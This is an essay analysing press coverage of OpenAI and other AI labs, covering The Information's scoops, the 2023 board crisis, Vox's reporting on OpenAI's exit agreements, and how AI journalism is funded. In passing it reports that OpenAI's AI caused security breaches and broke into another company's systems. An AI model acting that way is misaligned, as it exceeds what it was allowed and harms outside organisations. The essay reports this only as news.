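Later stories covered the consequences. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others. In October, *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in the AI Agenda newsletter, covered Altman's briefing to staff on proposals for slowing AI development. In November, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other leaders had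 spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire is a start-up that tries to work out why AI models behave as they do.

In 2026 The Information began reporting regularly on AI companies' dealings with the US government. On May 20 it reported that White House officials had briefed AI companies on a planned order under which government agencies would review advanced models before release, a story Reuters relayed in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). On July 28 it wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders dislike each other, were working together in Washington as the administration finished its rules. The site's most widely repeated government scoop of the summer came between those two stories.

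### How one scoop got past the paywall

On June 24, 2026, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The Information published the story the same day, citing the memo and two people familiar with the matter, with most of the article behind its paywall.

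The main facts were free to read within hours. A Reuters report by Juby Babu, which attributed its facts entirely to The Information, ran the same day and appeared on a local radio station's website. Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model* gave traders more details from the article, including Altman's visit to Washington in early June, and tagged the item with several currencies and Microsoft's shares.

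Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) confirmed the request on Thursday through its own source and noted that The Information had reported the memo earlier. The Miami Herald wrote that Reuters later confirmed the request too. By Friday, Tom's Guide had brought the story to ordinary ChatGPT users in *Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch its next model* (2026), and Fortune (2026) had credited The Information with reporting it first. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions.

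So the paywall kept the news from the public for a few hours at most, and Axios's separate source made the claim stronger than in the original. Those who repeated the story were less careful about crediting where it came from. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, credited the scoop to The Intercept, a different outlet with a similar name. A reader who followed that credit would have looked in the wrong place for the evidence, which was behind The Information's paywall.

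Lessin told Owen (2016), in *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on how she’s scaling an already-expensive subscription product*, that having big news organisations follow The Information's stories was an important source of growth. By about 2021 the site was also letting non-subscribers read at least half of its stories in exchange for an email address.

However, the GPT-5.6 story was unusually easy for other outlets to repeat. It fitted into one sentence, involved the president's administration and concerned a product that millions of people were waiting for. A long account of how a safety team lost an argument would be harder for Reuters to summarize or for Axios to confirm in an afternoon, so more of it would probably reach only subscribers.

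### What investors want to read

Only about half of subscribers worked in technology by 2021, and by 2022 roughly a third of readers worked in financial services. The Information has sought these readers since at least 2016, when it launched a $10,000 subscription for professional investors. It included monthly calls on which the newsroom would share some of what its reporters were hearing. Lessin told Owen that investors could "literally directly profit off some of our scoops and exclusives". She added that the calls could include material not valuable enough to the wider readership to publish as a story.

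Readers who trade on the news will pay more for a revenue forecast than for a story about a chatbot that harmed a teenager, unless the harm threatens the company's value. The Information is therefore probably strongest on money and likely to approach safety through its business consequences. The Goodfire story fits that pattern, since its headline gives the possible price of the deal but omits the security breaches described in the article. The site has also expanded its finance reporting to cover AI's effects on Wall Street.

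The interests of investors and the public overlap. A model that breaks into another company's systems is a danger to outsiders and a legal risk to its maker, so subscribers had good reason to read about OpenAI's alarmed employees. The site's coverage is more likely to fall short on harms that cost a lab nothing, such as bad working conditions at a contractor or a misleading product that sells well. Nobody has counted the site's stories by subject, and a list of prominent headlines isn't enough to tell how large that gap is.

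CJR described complaints that Lessin was too close to the people she covered, many of whom also subscribed. She is married to an investor, Sam Lessin, and ten of the 11 most highly valued technology companies had subscriptions at the time. She replied that failing to write stories subscribers know to be "true and tough" would be "bad for business", because readers inside the industry can recognise a puff piece.

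The Information's record partly supports Lessin's argument. In 2016 the site published a 4,000-word investigation of Tony Fadell, the founder of the smart-home company Nest, whom one executive accused of acting like a tyrant. Fadell later announced he was stepping down. In a letter marking its fifth anniversary, the site also listed its reporting on sexual harassment allegations at the investment firms Binary Capital and DFJ. These were serious stories about powerful people and went well beyond share prices, but the victims mostly belonged to the circles that subscribe to The Information. Lessin's argument explains why insiders would punish the site for missing such a story, but that pressure gives less protection to people the subscribers never meet.

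In the same letter, Lessin attacked what she called "agenda journalism", in which reporters play to public opinion and celebrate companies' failures. She argued that nobody pays year after year to hear what they already believe. This is too strong as a general rule, since many partisan publications have loyal subscribers, but it is more convincing for readers who lose money when they are wrong.

### Who gains from a leaked forecast

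A leaked forecast shows what a company told someone it expected, which may differ from what will happen. OpenAI's projections of 220 million paying users and $102 billion in advertising revenue would both help a company raise money. By September 2026, OpenAI was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. An executive might leak an optimistic forecast to help the company raise money, a shareholder might leak one to help sell shares, and an employee might leak one simply because it was interesting. The published stories do not identify the source, so readers cannot tell which of these motives, if any, was behind the leak.

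Lessin told Owen in 2016 that companies and sources "mislead reporters constantly", particularly over difficult stories about their business, and that reporters needed a thick skin. Her remedy was to hire people who had a record of reporting hard stories. That should help a newsroom catch a forged document or a false claim, but a genuine forecast can be too optimistic even if nobody lied to the reporter.

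A reporter who stays on the beat can check whether a company met its earlier goals. OpenAI had hoped that ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. On July 28, 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Erin Woo used figures that OpenAI had shared internally to report that ChatGPT was only then approaching that number.

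## Who reported what in OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By late the following Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, so the directors could remove Altman without asking investors, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Four directors voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

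Reporters published new details almost hourly. Several of the participants later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so readers can compare much of that week's coverage with their testimony.

### Five days of scoops

No outlet broke the news of Altman's dismissal, because the board had kept its plan secret from reporters as well as from him. OpenAI announced it in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and The Information had published an item by 1:00 p.m. Pacific time. That evening Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, posted a timeline on X, according to which the board had told Altman only minutes before it told the public. Casey Newton later reported in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* that the directors had hurried because they expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them.

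At 1:42 p.m., The Information reported, probably before anyone else, that OpenAI was preparing a meeting for its shocked staff. It then published several exclusives from inside the company. It reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and new interim chief executive, had said Microsoft had "utmost confidence" in OpenAI. It also reported that employees had disagreed about AI safety before the dismissal, and that three senior researchers had resigned.

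On Saturday morning The Information quoted an internal memo that blamed a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". That afternoon The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the board was discussing Altman's return. The Verge cited multiple people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters item *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (Kaur, 2023). A Wisconsin radio station's website carried the Reuters item at 4:57 p.m. If that is Central time, The Verge's report came at least 50 minutes before The Information's item on investors' efforts to reinstate Altman, which appeared at 3:47 p.m. Pacific.

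Bloomberg and The Information competed most closely on Sunday night. Robison (2023), in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, wrote that Bloomberg had reported Murati was working to rehire Altman and Brockman. Minutes later, The Information reported, based on an announcement Sutskever had made to staff, that Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear would replace Murati and that Altman would not return. Both stories could have been accurate when they appeared, because Murati may still have been trying to bring Altman back after the board had chosen someone else.

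Shortly after midnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced on X that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. At 6:49 on Monday morning, The Information reported that OpenAI employees were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. The journalist Kara Swisher also posted about the employees' letter on X that morning. Hundreds of people had signed it, so the news could not have stayed exclusive for long. The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

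On Tuesday, Bloomberg reported talks involving Altman, Shear and D'Angelo, citing unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board in Talks With Sam Altman for Possible Return*. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle to reappoint Altman. On Wednesday night, Reuters and The Information published stories about a research project called Q*, which suggested a new explanation for the crisis.

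The Information's work that week won the 2023 breaking news award from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an association of business journalists. Eight reporters shared the award. In a comment published by The Information, the judges called the stories "well-sourced" and said they gave "good, real-time context". Those are fair criteria for breaking news, but the judges could not have known how much the sources had left out.

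### Who wanted to talk

Executives had an obvious reason to talk to reporters, since many wanted Altman back and all of them needed to hold the company together. Investors and employees who hoped to sell shares had money at stake. Before the dismissal, a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy up to $1 billion of shares from existing holders at an $86 billion valuation. The sale stopped when Altman left and resumed when he returned, according to a report by The Information summarised in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023).

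The directors said almost nothing to explain themselves. Ronan Farrow, who later investigated the affair for The New Yorker, said in Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future* that the board had followed legal advice not to explain the firing fully. He said some of those involved now call that advice bad. Newton, who thought the directors had handled the dismissal terribly, wrote that "in the end their silence doomed them".

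The Information published ten short news items about the crisis between Friday afternoon and Monday morning. Seven had headlines about what OpenAI's executives, employees or investors, or Microsoft or its shareholders, had said or done. One headline gave the board's reason for dismissing Altman. The imbalance arose partly because Altman's supporters were doing most of the newsworthy things, such as resigning and writing letters. But a story that accurately quotes an executive, two investors and a worried engineer, and adds that the board did not comment, will still make the dismissal look inexplicable.

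McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). An employee who received such a call could then have repeated that view to a reporter as their own.

In June 2023, five months before the crisis, Jessica Lessin wrote a column in The Information about how Altman worked the press and Congress. According to the headline, she knew this "from experience". The Information also published her recollection of the crisis, which she first learned about from a stream of notifications on her phone. One sender couldn't wait for the site's "read on this one". Readers wanted an explanation as well as the news, but the people who could best explain the decision weren't speaking.

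The outlets all gained from being first, despite their different business models. The Information needs exclusives to keep its subscribers, Bloomberg and Reuters sell news to traders for whom minutes matter, and The Verge relied heavily on advertising. Directors probably weren't going to reply to reporters, and a reporter who waited for a reply could lose the story.

### Was Altman about to return?

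From Saturday afternoon until Sunday night, readers had good reason to think Altman would soon be back. The Verge had reported talks with the board, The Information had reported the investors' campaign, and Bloomberg had reported Murati's plan. OpenAI's executives were telling employees much the same. When Sutskever announced Shear's appointment, The Information wrote that the decision "flew in the face of" what executives had told staff on Saturday and early Sunday. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fiasco* reproduced the passage.

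Two days later Bloomberg reported that the directors had largely refused to communicate with Altman over the weekend, which is hard to reconcile with the report that they had been discussing his return. The Information also described a weekend of negotiations with the board, so the most likely explanation is that talks did take place, but mostly through intermediaries such as executives and investors. These intermediaries wanted a deal and were in a good position to tell reporters how well the talks were going, but they could not say how the directors would vote.

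Altman did return, but later than the reports had suggested and on different terms. Newton reported that Altman's team had originally wanted every director to resign. By holding out until Tuesday, the directors kept D'Angelo on the board, gave those departing a say in choosing new members and secured an independent investigation. Altman and Brockman also stayed off the new board. Readers who believed on Saturday that the matter was nearly settled would not have known that the directors could still bargain.

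Optimistic reports may also have helped bring about Altman's return. Employees would have found it easier to sign the letter if he seemed likely to win. Nobody can measure that effect, and Microsoft's offer of jobs probably mattered more. A lawyer for OpenAI said Nadella's 2026 testimony was that of a partner, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* described Microsoft as instrumental in Altman's reinstatement and the choice of a new board.

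### The letter about Q*

Speculation about a secret breakthrough began before Reuters reported one. On the Monday of the crisis, the business magazine Fast Company asked whether a breakthrough had caused the dismissal, relying only on posts on X. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* called the article unredeemable, but noted that Reuters then seemed to confirm its main idea.

The Reuters story appeared on Wednesday night. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source linked the letter to Q*, a model that could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students. The same source said Murati had told employees that the letter prompted the board's actions. Reuters acknowledged that it had not seen the letter and that its sources described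 the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances.

Reuters distributed the story in several versions. One called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", and another called them "a key development ahead of" the dismissal. A third, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), had similar wording, but the web address of that copy preserves a headline in which the letter precipitated the dismissal. Reuters therefore appears to have retreated from saying that the letter helped cause the dismissal to saying only that it came first.

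OpenAI disputed the story within hours. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton told The Verge (2023) that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told the site that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions. Two people who knew the project confirmed to the magazine that it existed, but doubted it was a breakthrough worth fearing.

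Pixel Envy pointed out that The Verge had one anonymous source for its denial and Reuters had two for its claim. But the number of sources was a weak guide to which report was right, because a director would know what the board had received, while a researcher might know only what colleagues had written or meant to send. Newton talked to sources close to OpenAI and its board for several days, then reported that the board had never received a letter about Q*.

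The Information's story made a smaller claim, that Q* had raised concerns among some staff about whether OpenAI had proper safeguards for commercialising such advanced models. Stephanie Palazzolo later described the article in The Information as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters', and explained that the model could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before, which was difficult for AI models in 2023.

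Altman then called the Q\* reports "an unfortunate leak". BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real, but he could at least as well have been referring to a leak about the project as to a leak of a letter. In the same interview, Murati said the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

Later evidence mostly contradicts the idea that Q* caused the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the promised investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Toner, who had no reason to help the company, gave an account under oath that also centred on trust. Some researchers may still have written a letter that never reached the directors. Q* was a real project and some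 staff were probably worried about it, so The Information's narrower version has held up better.

### What the witnesses said under oath

Sutskever answered questions from Musk's lawyers on October 1, 2025. In the transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he confirmed sending the independent directors a 52-page memo with screenshots before the dismissal. He had not sent it to the whole board, which also included Altman and Brockman, because he was holding the discussions with the independent directors.

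The board had a long written case against Altman throughout the week when it seemed unable to make one. No outlet appears to have published the memo at the time. The Information and its competitors had sources throughout the company, but only a few people had the most important document, and they had decided not to talk.

At the trial in spring 2026, Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said in video testimony that the process began when Sutskever confided in her. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed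 chaos* reported that Murati was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

These accounts support the reason OpenAI gave on the first afternoon. The phrase "not consistently candid" now reads as a short and badly explained version of what the directors believed, though in 2023 it sounded evasive and many people assumed it concealed something more dramatic.

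The testimony also helps to judge The Information's first-night story, which suggested that disagreements over safety could explain Altman's abrupt departure. McCauley did connect safety to the departure, testifying to growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. But her complaint was that she could not trust what Altman told the board, which is a different problem from a disagreement over how fast to release products. Readers who saw the crisis as a fight between cautious scientists and an ambitious businessman had a simpler picture than the one the directors later gave.

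Musk's lawyer Steven Molo listed four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. The four are not neutral, since Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned and Sutskever has since started his own AI company. Their accounts also have weak points. Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal, and Field wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents mostly confused her own account.

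KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026. Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-seeking company, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman as chief executive.

### How long the explanation took

The fast reporting was mostly accurate about events but much weaker on why the board had acted. Within hours, readers usually knew who was running OpenAI, who had resigned and what the staff were threatening, sometimes before the company confirmed it.

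That information came out slowly. Before the end of 2023, reporters had learned from people familiar with the matter that Sutskever was upset that Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, and had told fellow directors that the promotion was part of a long-running tendency to set employees against one another. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that his 2023 memo had made a similar complaint about Altman's treatment of executives, so those anonymous sources had been reliable. In May 2024 Toner gave her first detailed public account. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) included in its headline one of her most striking claims, that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

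The fullest journalistic account was The New Yorker's investigation of Altman by Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on April 6, 2026. They worked on it for 18 months, according to Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. It ran to 16,000 words, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They interviewed more than a hundred people and used hundreds of pages of internal records, including Sutskever's memos and notes Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. They described the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

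Farrow and Marantz had advantages that nobody had in November 2023. Farrow told Decoder that people had become more willing to talk. Musk also promoted the investigation on X as his case against OpenAI reached court, Platformer reported. His interest in the case doesn't make the documents less genuine, and the article was less one-sided than his use of it. Several former colleagues called Altman a liar, but one former director told the reporters that Altman "believes the shifting realities of his sales pitches as he's saying them".

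## Vox's Future Perfect: a section funded partly by donors

In May 2024, six months after OpenAI's board crisis, Kelsey Piper of Vox's Future Perfect reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Vox receives grants from donors but relies mainly on advertising and memberships.

### How the section started

Future Perfect grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Dylan Matthews, a Vox correspondent, and Ezra Klein, a co-founder of the site, had argued for years about whether journalists covered the things that mattered most. In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to an effective altruism conference, Kelsey Piper said that when both men worked at the Washington Post, Matthews would ask whether some procedural fight in the Senate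 was important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria".

The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $380,000 over 14 months to test the idea, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). The section opened on October 15, 2018. The grant helped pay for new writers, including Piper, an editor and a social media manager, and it let Matthews leave the politics beat. The grant came to about $326,000 a year for a team of six, so Vox probably covered some of the cost itself.

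*Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the same movement, reported that Rockefeller gave "very little editorial direction". The grant had more effect on how Vox judged the section's work. Piper said many Vox departments had page-view targets, but Future Perfect did not need a certain number of views to survive. Vox still sold advertising on the section's articles and treated the income as a bonus.

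### Who has paid for it

Rockefeller did not renew its grant. Piper said that the foundation wasn't especially unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch from what it normally funded. EA Forum's *Future Perfect*, a page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists the major donors that followed, without amounts: James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators (which recommends animal charities) in 2020–2021, and the BEMC Foundation in 2021–2023. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine people.

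BEMC is the donor most relevant to Future Perfect's AI coverage. In 2025, the section's articles about Anthropic carried a disclosure that BEMC helped fund the section, that the foundation's main funder had been an early investor in Anthropic, and that BEMC had no editorial input.

The most embarrassing grant came from Building a Stronger Future, a family foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried ran with his brother. It gave Future Perfect $200,000 for work on obstacles to technological progress, and also funded other newsrooms, including ProPublica (2022). FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Bankman-Fried founded, collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors charged him with fraud the following month.

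Vox put the project on hold and said it would hand over the remaining money if someone created a restitution fund, according to Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant*. Mediaite quoted a spokesperson who said $14,000 "was suspended" before the news of the alleged fraud broke. This is probably a slip for "spent", in which case about $186,000 remained. The grant was small for a company of Vox Media's size, but it shows that a newsroom that relies on donors can lose a project because of something a donor did in an unrelated business.

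### Covering AI before ChatGPT

Piper's account suggests that the grants protected stories about global health, such as those on malaria, more than stories about AI. She told the conference that AI articles attracted a fair number of readers, whereas global health articles seldom reached many people beyond a loyal 10,000 or so. She expected that without grants, Vox would keep the writers but shift them towards AI and plant-based meat, which were already popular.

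Donors helped Vox hire a reporter who then spent years covering AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, keeps a list of press coverage called *In the News*. The list includes Vox's "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity" under October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

Piper also interviewed Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI in 2019, the same year they met Karen Hao. Brockman told her OpenAI wanted "broad input" on how to govern a technology that could change the world. In 2023 Future Perfect put Jan Leike, an OpenAI safety researcher, on its annual list of 50 people. When Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, Piper already knew what they had worked on and what OpenAI had said about outside scrutiny.

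### The exit contract

Sutskever and Leike had together led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever left with a friendly message. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", then explained several days later that he thought the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Other former employees said almost nothing, so outsiders speculated about a secret project or a delayed purge after the board crisis.

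On Friday, May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) gave a simpler explanation. Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

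Equity is part ownership of a company, and it "vests" when an employee has worked long enough to earn it. Start-ups often pay lower salaries and make up the difference in equity, so employees think of vested equity as pay they have already received. At OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars. Secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely threaten to take back vested equity.

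Equity documents that Piper later published show that OpenAI required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the shares they had already earned, which OpenAI called vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, and an employee who read the documents on joining could reasonably have expected nothing more. But the release OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the lifelong ban on criticism and the secrecy clause.

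The secrecy clause prevented people who signed from warning colleagues about the rest of the arrangement, and people still at OpenAI had little reason to ask. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

The agreement may also help explain why reporters covering the board crisis heard mostly from Sam Altman's supporters. Former employees who viewed him less favourably could have balanced those accounts, but many had equity to lose.

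### What Altman said he knew

OpenAI did not reply to Piper before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked OpenAI whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

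The next day Altman acknowledged on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it and was already changing the language. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) quotes a post in which he apologised and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He said he had not known about the provision and should have.

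By then Piper was reading hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Her follow-up story, on May 22, reproduced several that bore the signatures of OpenAI's leaders:

- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then a vice-president, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep vested units.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.
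- Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, dated April 10, 2023. These papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a former employee's equity or stop them from selling it.

Business Insider picked out the third document because it was the hardest to reconcile with Altman's statement. Piper asked OpenAI whether there was a contradiction, but the company did not answer that question. The papers show that Altman formally approved the clause, which was unusual enough that someone must have chosen to include it. His signature does not prove that he read it, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare for them.

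Kwon's explanation has a similar problem. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Lightcap signed exit papers with the same kind of language on April 29, 2024, probably after the team noticed the provision.

The follow-up also reported that in two cases OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign their exit papers, although the equity documents allowed 60. One employee who asked for two more weeks received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

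One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel the person's equity and said instead that they could not take part in future tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for employees and former employees to sell their shares to investors. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so someone excluded from these sales might wait years to sell their shares. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity, although the new threat was almost as strong as the old one.

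### What OpenAI changed

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on May 22. The next day OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also freeing most of them from the ban on criticism and removing it from its standard exit papers.

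OpenAI said it had begun fixing the problem before Vox's first story, so it might have changed the form anyway for employees who left later. But it released former employees six days after that story and one day after the follow-up, and Bloomberg reported that staff had been raising concerns since Vox published. Quartz also linked the reversal to the documents leaked to Vox.

The release did not cover former employees whose ban on criticism was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people seem the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may have had the most to say. OpenAI also told Piper that former employees had always been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. She pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let people sell regardless of what they had signed or said.

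In June, Kokotajlo and other whistleblowers accused OpenAI of racing recklessly to build AGI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted a New York Times report in which they also complained of "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet, including the non-disparagement agreements. Vox's story had already made the terms of those agreements public, though it did not free Kokotajlo to speak, because he had never signed one.

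### Whether it matters who paid

Vox (2026) says in the July 2026 version of its ethics guidelines that grants and individual donations do not affect its editorial independence, and that it never removes an article at the direction of an advertiser or funder. It promises a disclosure when it writes about "a company with which Vox has a current grant funding or investment relationship". Read literally, that promise doesn't cover past funders, or foundations that aren't companies. The disclosures about BEMC and Anthropic went further than this wording required.

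Even with a firewall, donors can influence a section by choosing to fund it. Animal Charity Evaluators funded a section that already covered factory farms, so it did not need to suggest a story about them. Effective altruists tend to worry more than most people about AI causing a catastrophe, and a section inspired by their movement will tend to investigate AI labs from that angle. A donor more concerned about copyright or the pay of data workers might have funded a different team, which would have found different stories.

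Piper saw some of this danger. In her 2019 talk, she said the section probably would not take money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because that would make it harder for readers, "and possibly us", to feel that the writers could say what they thought. She also said Future Perfect would investigate GiveWell, a charity evaluator it often recommended, if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. But she invited effective altruists to email her when they thought an article did more harm than good, which could let them influence coverage without funding it. She mentioned AI as a subject on which many of them feared bad publicity.

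A more specific worry is that donors with stakes in Anthropic could gain from a story that made researchers less willing to work for OpenAI. BEMC's main funder had invested in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's firms put about $500 million into it in 2022. There is no sign that any donor suggested or shaped Piper's investigation, which relied on documents from former employees. Still, readers would be right to want the disclosure on articles about OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

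The best reply is that readers can check the documents, whoever paid for the reporting. Vox published the exit agreements and the signatures, and OpenAI apologised without disputing that they were genuine. This is a convincing defence of the story's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether Future Perfect would have pursued similar papers from Anthropic with the same energy, because readers can only check documents that a reporter has looked for and found.

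Vox's parent company also stood to make money from OpenAI. On May 29, a week after the follow-up, Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, which the two companies were presumably negotiating while Piper was reporting. The prospect of a deal did not stop Vox from running a story that damaged OpenAI, whether her editors knew about the talks and published anyway or the separation between business and editorial staff kept them from knowing.

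### The section in 2026

Piper left Vox in 2025 for The Argument, a new magazine run by the journalist Jerusalem Demsas. Matthews left that December for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to YesPress' *From Writing About Doing Good to Actually Doing It*. Piper had thought the section should probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy, among other organisations. None of the three original writers remained, as Abby Higgins was already absent from the staff list by 2022.

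Lupa Systems (2026), James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of Vox, New York Magazine and the Vox Media podcast network on July 8. The three now form a subsidiary that keeps the Vox Media name, and Jim Bankoff, a co-founder of the old company, is its chief executive. Six weeks after the purchase, Vox laid off four employees and reorganised its coverage around five core areas, Katz (2026) reported in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*.

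Vox still lists grants among its income sources, alongside advertising and memberships. Donors can pay for a replacement reporter, but the new hire would lack the contacts Piper built over more than five years. The site's owner also decides whether to keep a section for donors to support.

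## Fellowships and grants that pay for AI reporting

Donors helped pay for a section of Vox's site. Donors can also support AI coverage through an intermediary that picks and trains reporters and pays them while they work in other organisations' newsrooms. The main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its fellows have worked at several outlets that investigate frontier labs, including The Information and TIME. One fellow's story about OpenAI led the company to complain to NBC News.

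### Where Tarbell gets its money

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's income from 2022 to 2026 at about $26.0 million. Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $23.1 million of this, or 89%. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI risks, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

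Manifund's database lacks several donors listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so Coefficient Giving's true share of Tarbell's funding is probably a little lower. But Tarbell could hardly operate at its present size without Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, initially filed an early $575,000 grant for the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", rather than treating it as support for a journalism charity. By February 2025 it had raised the grant to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. The label shows what the funder hoped to achieve, though it doesn't bind recipients.

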